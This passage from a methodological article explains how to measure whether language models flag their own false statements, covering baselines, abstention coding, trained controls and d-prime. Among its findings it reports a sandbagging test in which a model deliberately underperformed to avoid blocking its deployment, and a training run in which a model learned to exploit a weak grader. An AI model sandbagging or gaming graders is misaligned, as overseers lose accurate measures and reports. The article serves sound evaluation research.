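| Acknowledges that it is false, but not as a failure | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure whether it is false | 30 | 14 |
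| Does not mention it | 120 | 118 |
| Claims that it is true | 44 | 44 |
| Detection rate if "unsure" is a miss | 6/200 = 3% | 24/200 = 12% |
| Detection rate if "unsure" is a flag | 36/200 = 18% | 38/200 = 19% |

The same reports show that the treatment produced a gain of one percentage point if "unsure" counts as a flag and nine points if it doesn't. Counting "unsure" means defining a flag as any mark that a statement is or may be false, which suits a system in which a person checks every doubtful statement. If software withdraws only the statements that the model marks as false, "unsure" counts as a miss.

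The shift OpenAI found is valuable under either rule, because a definite admission tells the reader more than expressed doubt, and training did not cause a matching rise in admissions where nothing had gone wrong. A single detection rate cannot show both the number of flags and how definite they are, so a study should report the count in each category.

A strict scheme can also leave out real admissions. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the model's instructions said that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. Training seemed to make its confessions worse. But when Barak and colleagues read the reports, most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay below the threshold. Someone who wanted to know whether the answers were wrong would count those reports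 as flags.

### Answers the model withheld

A model that declines to answer makes no false statement to flag, so a withheld answer belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the detection rate. How withheld answers are counted matters because models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they decline.

A 2026 comparison similar to OpenAI's 2025 comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test instructs models to answer only if they are confident (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, with a net score of 20 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). In March, it reported 55% and a net score of 33 for Gemini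 3.1 Pro Preview. The newer and harder *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows a wider gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon. The table gives the shares calculated from the published scores. For the AA-Omniscience models, the last column includes a few partly correct answers.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |
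| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, AA-Omniscience | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Suppose each model responds to 100 SimpleQA questions in these proportions and then checks its answers. The flag counts below are invented to show the effect on a detection rate. In this example, o4-mini flags 14 of its 75 errors and gpt-5-thinking-mini flags 5 of its 26.

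| Coding of withheld answers (invented flags) | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left out | 14/75 = 19% | 5/26 = 19% |
| Counted as unflagged errors | 14/76 = 18% | 5/78 = 6% |
| Counted as flagged errors | 15/76 = 20% | 57/78 = 73% |

The two models flag their own errors equally well, but the second rule makes gpt-5-thinking-mini look three times worse than o4-mini, and the third makes it look nearly four times better.

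Published studies differ just as much in how they score abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four widely used benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, give no credit for it, so a withheld answer scores the same as a wrong one. *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) counts refusals of answerable questions as errors. An instruction to abstain raised these refusals from 6.1% to 27.6% and reduced every category of wrong answer, so the types of error changed more than the total number. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a correct abstention as an accurate response. In one of its tests, the model should abstain on all 100 questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100% on it.

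Keeping three categories avoids both problems. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, has a judge label each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses the same three grades on AA-Omniscience. It reports that Opus 5 was 11% more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated 6% more. If these are percentage points, the share of withheld answers fell by about 17 points, which explains how both figures could rise.

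A study that counts abstentions separately may still include them in the denominator of its "hallucination rate". Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. By that definition, gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 33% (26/78). OpenAI divides by all questions and reports 26%.

A refusal can contain a false statement. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that do not exist and examines 64 responses in which a model abstained. In 23 of them the model made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 contained false information. These claims need labels like any others, even though the model did not answer the main question. A response such as "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1912" is a hedged answer rather than an abstention, because the model still gives a date.

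### Writing the rules before the runs

Two ways of coding "unsure", three of coding withheld answers and two of coding unreadable replies give 12 possible detection rates for a single set of replies. An experimenter who chooses among them after seeing the results can easily pick the one that most favours the treatment, even unintentionally.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) shows how specific written rules can be. A response counts as a correct abstention if the model finishes its reasoning and either writes "I don't know" or gives a reason why the question has no answer. It counts as a hallucinated answer if the model gives any other final answer without such a reason. A third category covers responses in which the model is still reasoning after 10,000 tokens. Experimenters can draft rules like these on a small pilot set and have two people code the same replies to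 find cases the rules don't settle.

The rules must also recognise doubt in whatever form each condition produces it. If only the treatment prompt asks for tags, a coder who counts only tags will find no flags in the baseline, even if the model wrote "this date may be wrong". The experimenter should fix the coding scheme before running either condition, and the coder should apply it identically to both without knowing which condition a response came from. The coder also shouldn't see the ground-truth labels, since knowing that a statement is false makes a vague remark look like a flag.

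## Matching the baseline and treatment conditions

A common mismatch is to compare a treatment in which the model is told to flag its false statements with a baseline that lacks this instruction. In the baseline, the model is only answering questions, so it flags an error only if it happens to comment on it. The treatment also includes a format for flagging and often room to reason first. If detection rises from 3% to 12%, the instruction alone may account for most of the increase.

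### What the baseline asks for

Researchers can measure how much the request contributes by adding baselines that ask for progressively more. Suppose the treatment in the invented example tells the model to write out the evidence against each statement before giving a verdict, while the original baseline doesn't ask it to check anything. The table adds three baselines between these two.

| Prompt (invented counts) | False flagged (of 200) | True flagged (of 800) | Treatment's lead in detection | Question the comparison answers |
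|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| No request | 6 (3%) | 8 (1%) | 9 points | Does the whole package catch more errors than leaving the model alone? |
| Neutral request to review | 12 (6%) | 20 (2.5%) | 6 points | Does it catch more than a second look would? |
| Direct request to mark false statements | 20 (10%) | 48 (6%) | 2 points | Does the method help once the model knows it should flag? |
| Direct request, equal reasoning length | 22 (11%) | 56 (7%) | 1 point | Does writing out contrary evidence help more than other reasoning of the same length? |
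| Treatment | 24 (12%) | 64 (8%) | | |

All four comparisons are valid, but they support different claims. A company whose product doesn't include a request for flags can use the 9-point figure to estimate what it would gain by adding the treatment. Only the last comparison, which shows a 1-point difference, can support a claim that contrary evidence helps a model catch its errors. In this example, 7 of the 9 points come from asking for a review and then for flags.

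Kadotani and colleagues asked directly about misinformation in both conditions, so being asked to flag it can't explain why the reasoning step raised detection. But the baseline had no reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether the content of the reasoning mattered or only its length.

The wording of each request matters too. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models review their answers to maths and common-sense questions and then answer again. In one prompt, they told the model to find problems with its answer, which presupposes that there are some. In another, they told it that the answer could be correct or incorrect.

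They tried three review prompts on Llama 2 70B, using 200 maths questions and 200 common-sense questions. Its accuracy in maths was 62.0% before the review and 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0% after one round, depending on the prompt. On the common-sense questions, the prompts ranked in the opposite order, from 37.5% for the one that did worst in maths to 24.0% for the one that did best. These figures measure revised answers rather than flags, but they suggest that a single wording poorly represents review requests in general. An experimenter should try several wordings of each baseline and report the range.

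Equal reasoning length is the hardest condition to arrange. A shared token limit doesn't ensure it, because the model may stop well short of the limit in one condition. The experimenter could ask the baseline model to restate each statement in other words, at about the length of the treatment's reasoning, and then report the average number of tokens in both conditions. Appending "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop also lengthens reasoning, but it would add a strong treatment to the baseline. When Tsui appended "Wait" to errors placed in models' own replies, the blind spot (the shortfall in recovering from such errors, compared with the same errors in a user's message) shrank by 89.3%.

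### Frozen answers and new answers

Experimenters can compare two conditions on the same answers or on different ones. In a frozen design, the model answers the questions once, the experimenter saves the answers before running either condition, and both conditions review the same text. The 200 false and 800 true statements stay the same, so a difference in flags must come from the review conditions or from chance. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are the right outcomes to report, and the shared statements allow a paired statistical test. The experimenter should keep all the answers, since keeping only the errors the baseline missed would bring back regression to the mean.

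Researchers comparing several models have to choose whose text to hold fixed. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) uses both options. In one test, each model continues from an opening passage of its own reasoning, in which the researchers have inserted an error. In the other, all the tested models continue from the same openings, written by a separate model. Shared text makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't test how a model handles its own words. A study comparing two prompts on one model can have both advantages by using the same text from that model under each prompt.

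In the second design, the flagging instruction is present while the model writes. The model produces new answers in each condition, and the instruction can change their content. For example, the model may leave out a date it is unsure of or decline to answer. The rewordings that Kim and colleagues tested show how large this effect can be.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in each condition. In the baseline, the model receives the instruction to check its work only after answering. In the treatment, the prompt includes advance notice of this check and an instruction to flag anything doubtful.

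| Invented example, new answers | Baseline | Treatment |
|---|---:|---:|
| True and unflagged | 780 | 740 |
| True and flagged | 20 | 30 |
| False and flagged | 40 | 13 |
| False and unflagged | 160 | 117 |
| Withheld | 0 | 100 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate | 40/200 = 20% | 13/130 = 10% |

In the table, the detection rate halves because flagged errors fall by about two thirds, while unflagged errors fall by only 27%, from 160 to 117. This can happen even if the model is no worse at judging any particular statement. Announcing the check can lead the model to leave out low-confidence statements, which it would otherwise have flagged.

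The main outcome in this design should be the number of unflagged false answers per 1,000 questions, because the treatment can't change the number of questions. It should be reported with the number of unflagged true answers, since a model that refused every question would have no unflagged errors. Here the treatment removes 43 unflagged errors, but also 40 unflagged correct answers that a reader could have used without further checking. The share of unflagged answers that are false falls from 17.0% (160 of 940) to 13.7% (117 of 857). Whether this improvement justifies withholding 100 answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

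These counts don't show whether the treatment made the model better at checking. To find out, the experimenter can save both sets of answers and have the model review each set with each condition's prompt.

| False answers flagged (invented) | Baseline answers (200 false) | Treatment answers (130 false) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline review prompt | 40 (20%) | 8 (6%) |
| Treatment review prompt | 60 (30%) | 13 (10%) |

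Within each column the text is the same, and in both columns the model catches more errors with the treatment prompt. The original comparison, between 40 of 200 and 13 of 130, hid this improvement because the errors that remain in the treatment answers are harder to catch. Readers who see only the original comparison could wrongly conclude that the instruction harmed detection.

### Flaws in early self-correction studies

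In self-correction research, a model reviews its answer and then revises it. Several early studies reported large improvements that disappeared once other researchers matched the conditions. Huang and colleagues traced these improvements to three flaws, each of which can also occur in a study of how often a model flags its own false statements.

Some experimenters used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same with GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round and was 41.8% after two.

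Guessing could have produced most of the first result. Each question has five options, so a model that answers wrongly and gets two more tries will find the right answer half the time by picking at random from the remaining four. That would raise accuracy from the published 75.8% to a calculated 87.9%. A study of flags would have an equivalent flaw if its treatment condition sent only known errors for review, because false alarms would be impossible.

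The second flaw was comparing methods that used different numbers of responses. One such method has several copies of a model debate an answer. On a set of school maths problems, a debate using nine responses scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But the matched baseline, a majority vote among nine independent responses, scored 88.2%.

Other studies gave the model poor instructions for its first attempt. In one study, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the initial prompt didn't make clear that it had to include all of them. In the review step, the model was told to find the missing ones, which raised the share of concepts included from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, and the first attempt reached 81.8%. Applying the original review procedure to these better answers lowered the share to 75.1%.

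Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found similar problems across a wider literature. They call a method unrealistic if it needs information that would not be available in actual use, such as the correct answers. They call a comparison unfair if the correction step has resources that the first attempt lacked. In one study, the examples showing the model how to make its first attempt had wrong labels. Other studies let the model search the web when correcting an answer but not when writing it, or trained the correcting model more heavily than the answering one.

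An unfair comparison can still be useful. If a method with web search produces better final answers than rival methods, a user may not care which step benefited from the search. But the comparison can't show that the model improved on the best first answer it could have given. Kamoi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which claim they are testing, and their checklists have different requirements for each.

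Kamoi and colleagues concluded from their review that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that a prompted model's own feedback reliably improved its answers on general tasks. Results were better with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training. They found that models could usually fix an error once they had good feedback about it, but had difficulty producing that feedback. They therefore recommend measuring error detection directly, as well as the quality of the revised answer.

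Later studies used different models and designs. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, none of which had the training in long written reasoning that many newer models receive. Tsui found that reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot. The poor results of 2023 should therefore not be taken to describe current systems, but the design flaws do not depend on which model is tested.

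*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) matched the number of reviews across conditions, using 30 pieces of code and writing that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the originals, each in a new session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), an earlier study of the same texts, a single new-session review found 27.1%. Comparing the mixed pair with that single review would have shown a gain of about 30 percentage points, of which a second review by the same model could account for about 16.

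The remaining 14 points may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from combining two different models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* shows how closely an experimenter can match two conditions. Tsui put an error in either the model's reply or the user's message, and kept the question, the temperature and the limit of 1,024 tokens the same. Tsui didn't ask the model to check anything in either condition, so the difference in results can't come from such a request. The table gives the share of items on which the model reached the right answer, averaged over 14 models that do not write out long reasoning.

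| Type of error | Items | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted, in one-step questions | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Planted, in school maths | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Made by a language model, in harder maths | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Both conditions should show the frozen text in the same place and describe its author in the same way. If the answer is in the model's turn in the baseline but in a user's message in the treatment, detection could rise because of the move alone.

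Two differences remain even in this design. The model can stop after an error in its own reply, but it has to write a new reply when the error is in a user's message. The error's place in the conversation also changes along with its author. Tsui acknowledges this and doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of authorship.

The instructions to the LLM judge also differ. For errors in the model's reply, they identify the wrong answer and specify that the model has to correct itself. For errors in a user's message, the judge only has to check whether the response contains the right answer and a sound critique of the user's answer. Three judges agreed on 95.0% of a sample, but that check compares judges rather than instructions. The difference in instructions is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in school maths, because the judge has the correct answer in both conditions. It would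 matter more in a study of flags, because the judge records whether the model admitted a mistake in one condition and whether it criticised the user correctly in the other, so flagging isn't measured the same way in both.

### What else to hold equal

**Model version.** A provider can change the model behind a name between runs. Both conditions should use the same dated version, and the experimenter should alternate between them instead of finishing one before starting the other. In the comparison of reviewers, Song collected the reviews by the original model before those by the other models, and recorded which model the software requested but not which one the provider supplied. A change in the service could therefore have affected only one group of reviews.

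**Sampling settings.** Temperature controls how often a model chooses something other than its most probable next word. Tsui ran the tests at temperature 0 and repeated them with the same prompt at 0.6. Most results barely changed, but Mistral Small's rate of recovering from errors in its own reply to one-step questions rose from 4.2% to 12.2%. When a baseline is this low, a difference in temperature can be mistaken for a treatment effect.

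**Number of attempts.** If a statement counts as flagged when any of several reviews flags it, more reviews will raise the detection rate. Suppose each baseline review in the invented example has a 3% chance of flagging a false statement and a 1% chance of flagging a true one. Four independent reviews would flag 1 − 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or 11.5%, of the false statements and 3.9% of the true ones. That nearly equals the treatment's 12% detection rate, with about half its 8% false-alarm rate. The real gain would be smaller because repeated reviews tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, a treatment that uses four reviews needs a baseline that uses four.

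**Token budget.** The same token limit can affect one condition more than another. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer for 77.5% of the harder maths errors in a user's message and 47.5% of those in its own reply. When Tsui raised the limit to 4,096, accuracy rose to 93.8% for errors in the user's message but only to 50.9% for errors in the model's own reply. The gap grew from 30 points to 43, probably because the shorter limit had cut off more of the replies to user errors. The limit made much less difference for most of the other models. A study should report how many replies reached the limit in each condition, and repeat the test with a higher limit if the numbers differ.

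**Examples in the prompt.** Worked examples can change how readily a model flags its own statements. If only the treatment prompt includes them, the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the new instruction. The baseline prompt should include the same example statements with the same verdicts, and leave out only the part under study.

**Tools and earlier context.** If the treatment has web search and the baseline doesn't, the comparison measures the value of the search. A difference in access to the original conversation is easier to overlook. In the earlier study, Song compared a model's review of a text in the conversation that had produced it with a review in a new session that contained only the text. The new session lacked both the model's earlier work and the user's request, so either could have caused any difference between the reviews.

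The difference between the conditions was uncertain. In the first run, the F1 score was 37.2% in a new session and 25.7% in the original conversation, and the first version of the paper reported a significant advantage for the new session. In the second run, the original conversation scored higher, 28.6% to 25.0%. Song later excluded a third run of the original-conversation condition because its records could not be verified as unedited model output. Over the remaining runs, the new session averaged 28.6% and the original conversation 27.1%, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.26). Even with perfectly matched contexts, the comparison would have needed several runs of each condition.

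**Output parser.** The program that reads the model's replies can create a difference between conditions if it fails more often in one of them. In the larger study, Song found that 14 failed sessions had been scored as reviews that found nothing. Five had timed out or crashed, and nine had output the program couldn't read. Eight of the 14 were in one condition, which had 90 sessions. Counting those eight as zeros lowers that condition's average detection rate by about 9% of its value (8/90).

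Song excluded the failures from the main analysis and also reported results with them counted as zero. Reporting both is sensible, because excluding failures favours a condition that tends to fail on difficult texts. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) proposes fixing the prompt, model settings and output limit before scoring. It also recommends recording each reply's length, how it ended, whether the parser could read it and which version of the scoring program was used.

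**Effort spent on the prompt.** Researchers tend to spend more time improving the treatment prompt than the baseline. If they also choose the best version by its score on the test items, some of the apparent improvement will be due to luck. Suppose the baseline and 20 treatment prompts each have an independent 3% chance of flagging each of the 200 false statements. On average, the best of the 20 will flag about 11 statements (5.5%), while the baseline will flag 6 (3%). Huang and colleagues recommend equal effort on both prompts. In practice, this means trying the same number of wordings for each, choosing the best wording of each on a separate set of statements, and running only those two on the test items.

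### Control models for trained treatments

When the treatment is additional training, the obvious baseline is the same model before training, as in *Spilling the Beans*. But almost any additional training can change how a model replies. The model may get more questions right, write longer answers or become used to follow-up questions. A control model separates these effects from the effect of learning to flag. It starts from the same weights and trains for the same number of steps on the same questions, but its training doesn't reward correct flagging.

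Suppose the original model flags 6 of the 200 frozen false statements, the control model 18 and the treatment model 24. The treatment model's flagging rate is 9 percentage points higher than the original model's. The control model's rate is 6 points higher, so 6 of the 9 points came from additional training of any kind and the other 3 from the flagging objective.

The experimenter has to choose what the control model trains on in place of the flagging examples. If the treatment model trains on conversations in which a user asks whether an answer was true, the control could train on the same conversations without that question. A stricter control keeps the question but shuffles the replies across conversations, so that they admit errors just as often but regardless of which answers were wrong. This control learns the format and how often to flag, but only the treatment model learns which statements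 to flag. Shuffled replies may also train the control to disregard any information it has about its own errors, which would exaggerate the treatment's advantage, so running both controls is worthwhile.

OpenAI compared its confession-trained model with a control trained the same way but without the confession channel. Researchers can use such a control to check whether learning to confess changed the model's main answers. To use it as a baseline for flags, they would also have to ask the control for a report, using the same system message.

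During confession training, a separate reward model scored the report, and this score never affected the reward for the main answer. The model therefore had no direct incentive to change its answers to have less to confess, but its answers could still change because the same weights produce both outputs. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader, and its answers became less accurate while its confessions became more accurate. In such a run, the number of failures would rise along with any rise in the confession rate.

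Trained models therefore need both kinds of test. A fixed set of statements from the original model shows whether training improved a model's checking, and new answers from the treatment and control models show how many unflagged errors a user would meet.

Combining two rates into one score can hide which of them changed. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections, and the blind spot fell by 76.0% across the three sets of errors. In school maths, the model's success rate on errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while its success rate on errors in a user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Because the blind spot is calculated from the ratio of these rates, both changes made it smaller. The reported blind spot after training was 35%. If the rate for errors in a user's message had stayed at 65.2%, it would have been 44% (calculated from the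 published rates).

Feng and colleagues trained 20 small models by one procedure with the same objective, yet two of them could differ by 60 points in the share of failures they flagged. When training outcomes vary this widely, a single treatment model and a single control are not enough. Researchers should train several models of each kind and compare the gap between the two groups with the variation within them.

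## Telling better detection from readier flagging

A prompt can raise the detection rate just by making a model flag more statements of every kind, without making it better at telling false statements from true ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes an extreme hypothetical case in which a person reports 100% confidence in every correct response and 99% in every incorrect one. These ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, but a researcher who counts confidence below 50% as a flag will find a detection rate of zero. With the same ratings, a cut-off of 99.5% gives a detection rate of 100%.

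### One number for discrimination, one for readiness

Signal detection theory measures discrimination and readiness to flag separately. It assumes that every statement gets an internal score for how suspect it is, and that the model flags the statement if the score exceeds a threshold. False statements score higher on average, but the scores of true and false statements overlap. The usual version of the theory assumes that each group's scores follow a normal curve and that both curves have the same width (the equal-variance assumption). Discrimination is then the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, written *d*′ ("d-prime"). Lowering the threshold makes the model flag more statements from both groups but leaves *d*′ unchanged.

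To calculate *d*′, we convert each rate into a position on a standard normal curve. The function z(*r*) gives the point that has a share *r* of the curve below it, so z(50%) is 0, z(16%) is about −1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. With *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate,

*d*′ = z(*D*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*D*) + z(*F*)].

The criterion, *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. At *c* = 0, the model misses false statements at the same rate as it flags true ones, and a positive *c* means that it flags less readily.

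| Invented example | Baseline | Treatment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection rate, *D* | 3% | 12% |
| False-alarm rate, *F* | 1% | 8% |
| z(*D*) | −1.881 | −1.175 |
| z(*F*) | −2.326 | −1.405 |
| *d*′ | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| *c* | 2.10 | 1.29 |

The share of false statements flagged quadrupled, but *d*′ fell by about half. The treated model flagged 12% of false statements and 8% of true ones. Under the equal-variance assumption, the baseline model would have flagged 17% of false statements if it had only lowered its threshold until it flagged 8% of true ones.

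Some common summary scores would hide this. In the invented example, F1 rises from 0.06 to 0.17. Overall accuracy falls, but only because most of the statements are true. If 80% of them were false and the two pairs of rates stayed the same, accuracy would rise from 22% to 28%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses building damage, likewise warns that when severe damage is common in the test set, a lower threshold can raise recall, accuracy and F1 even if discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

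*FearCaut-Qwen* classifies a change as a pure shift in threshold if *c* moves by more than 0.10 and *d*′ doesn't. That tolerance is too tight for small experiments. The baseline *d*′ of 0.45 is based on 6 detections and 8 false alarms, with an approximate 95% interval of 0 to 0.9. These data can't establish that discrimination fell, but they give no reason to think it improved.

A condition with no false alarms needs an adjustment because z(0) is minus infinity. A common adjustment adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of statements, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026). If the baseline had flagged 6 of the 200 false statements and none of the 800 true ones, its adjusted *d*′ would be 1.38. A single false alarm would lower that to 1.05, so a *d*′ based on this few flags deserves little weight.

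### Equal discrimination, different detection rates

Real models can differ in how readily they flag statements without differing in how well they detect false ones. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate session, asked whether they knew each answer. A "no" differs slightly from a flag because the model doesn't see its answer, but the same arithmetic applies. The table covers three commercial models that newer versions have replaced. The shares and their difference are calculated from the published figures.

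| Model | Said "no", answer wrong | Said "no", answer right | Difference (points) | *d*′ | Reports that matched correctness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 15.6% | 31.9 | 0.95 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 4.7% | 18.5 | 0.94 | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.6% | 3.0% | 8.5 | 0.68 | 90.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised twice as large a share of its errors as GPT-5.2, but its *d*′ was almost the same. It answered "no" more readily, which also made its false-alarm rate three times as high. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest raw agreement but the worst discrimination. It answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so answering "yes" every time would have matched correctness more often than its actual responses did.

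Park and colleagues also trained several small open-weight models, rewarding them for correct answers and for reports that matched correctness. For one of them, Qwen2.5 3B, *d*′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, but the detection rate fell from about 85% to 69%. The untrained model's detection rate was high because it said "no" to most questions, including 77% of those it answered correctly. Training reduced that false-alarm rate to 29%, so looking only at detection would wrongly suggest that the training had failed. The two detection rates come from different sets of errors, since the trained model also answered more questions correctly, and *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* cautions that this kind of sensitivity depends on how well the model does the underlying task. Using a frozen set of answers avoids that difficulty.

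Many models flag few statements by default, so a prompt could greatly increase the share of false statements they flag just by making them flag more readily, even if they get no better at telling false statements from true ones. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher for incorrect answers than for correct ones, so most of the mistakes were approvals of incorrect answers.

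Kumaran and colleagues report that when Gemma checked its own answers, *d*′ was 1.78 and the criterion, *c*, was 1.14 towards approval. When it checked planted wrong answers, ordered from most plausible to most absurd, *d*′ was 2.57, 3.07 and 5.08, and *c* fell to 0.78, 0.33 and 0.14. They conclude that the bias towards approval reflects the difficulty of the task and is not a fixed tendency. But *c* is measured from the midpoint between the peaks of the distributions for right and wrong answers, and that midpoint moves when the wrong answers become more obvious. Gemma still accepted at least 97% of the right answers in every test, so it was hardly any readier to flag them, even though *c* had dropped by a full unit. When two conditions use different false statements, the false-alarm rate (the share of right answers flagged) is a safer guide to readiness than *c*.

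Part of a model's apparent readiness to flag statements may be a preference for the word "yes" or "no". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "no" meant using it. Of 16 models, 12 remained reluctant to use the tool after the researchers separated out the preference for a word. For the other four, a preference for "no" accounted for most of the apparent reluctance. An experimenter can run the same check on flags by asking "Is this false?" and "Is this correct?" about the same statements.

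### Youden's J and the full curve

A simpler index, Youden's J, is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the invented example, it rises from 2 percentage points to 4 while *d*′ falls. The two differ because each measures the extra flags against a different baseline.

J can rise only if the extra flags land on false statements more often than random flags would. If the treatment kept all the baseline's flags, it newly flagged 9.3% of the false statements (18 of 194) and 7.1% of the true statements (56 of 792) that the baseline had left unflagged, which is slightly better than random. For *d*′ to rise, the extra flags must separate false statements from true ones better than the flags the baseline model would have added by lowering its threshold. This is a harder test, because a model with any discrimination would also do better than random flagging if it lowered its threshold.

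J therefore changes with readiness to flag even when discrimination is constant. With *d*′ fixed at 0.45, J is 2 points at the baseline's threshold and would reach 18 points at *c* = 0. When the detection rate starts very low, J is likely to rise with almost any encouragement to flag. Balanced accuracy has the same limitation because it equals (1 + J)/2. On a test of when to call a software tool, Dong and colleagues found balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 for two models with opposite faults. Gemma 2 9B rarely called the tool even when it should have, and Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many that didn't need it.

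The weak point of *d*′ is its assumption that scores have equal variance among true and false statements. If scores vary 1.3 times as widely among false statements as among true ones, then 3% detection with 1% false alarms lies on the same trade-off curve as 12% detection with 8% false alarms, and the treatment changed only the model's readiness to flag. If the scores of false statements vary even more widely, the treatment improved discrimination.

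The spread of a model's confidence can differ between right and wrong answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured confidence by the probability that four small models assigned to their own answers. On trivia questions, the spread for wrong answers ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 times the spread for right ones, depending on the model. On a second set of questions, the ratio for one model was 1.30. Written flags may behave differently from these probabilities, but equal variance is not a safe assumption.

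Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold removes the need for the assumption. If the treatment's curve is above the baseline's throughout, the treatment discriminates better. If the curves coincide, only the readiness to flag changed. If they cross, the better condition depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate, and the area under the curve (AUROC) doesn't show whether they cross. Averages over subjects can also mislead. In *HalluScan* (2026), models' ratings of their own confidence had an AUROC of 0.688 overall but only 0.555 on open-domain questions, close to guessing.

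Drawing the curve requires a graded score for each statement. Park and colleagues used the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the experimenter can try to move the threshold through the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, then had them judge each text. The higher figure made the models readier to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and left discrimination roughly unchanged. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text whichever figure it received.

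Changing the temperature is a poor way to shift the criterion alone. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that raising it changed both discrimination and the criterion. One reason to expect this is that temperature also changes the model's answers.

Labelling errors also distort these measures. In an early version of Cacioli's study of confidence, Mistral 7B ranked first of the four models by AUROC, but it ranked third after the labels were corrected.

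### How much of the reasoning gain is real

Kadotani and colleagues' test of planted one-phrase falsehoods has enough data for a useful *d*′. Its recall and precision imply that GPT-3.5 Turbo has a false-alarm rate of 3.8% when it answers directly and 11.3% when it reasons step by step. The table adds the test's other two models, with false-alarm rates calculated the same way.

| Model | Condition | *D* | *F* (calculated) | *d*′ | *c* |
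|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Direct | 21.9% | 3.8% | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reasoning | 58.2% | 11.3% | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Direct | 23.3% | 3.5% | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Reasoning | 58.4% | 10.4% | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Direct | 52.4% | 9.4% | 1.38 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reasoning | 68.5% | 8.3% | 1.87 | 0.45 |

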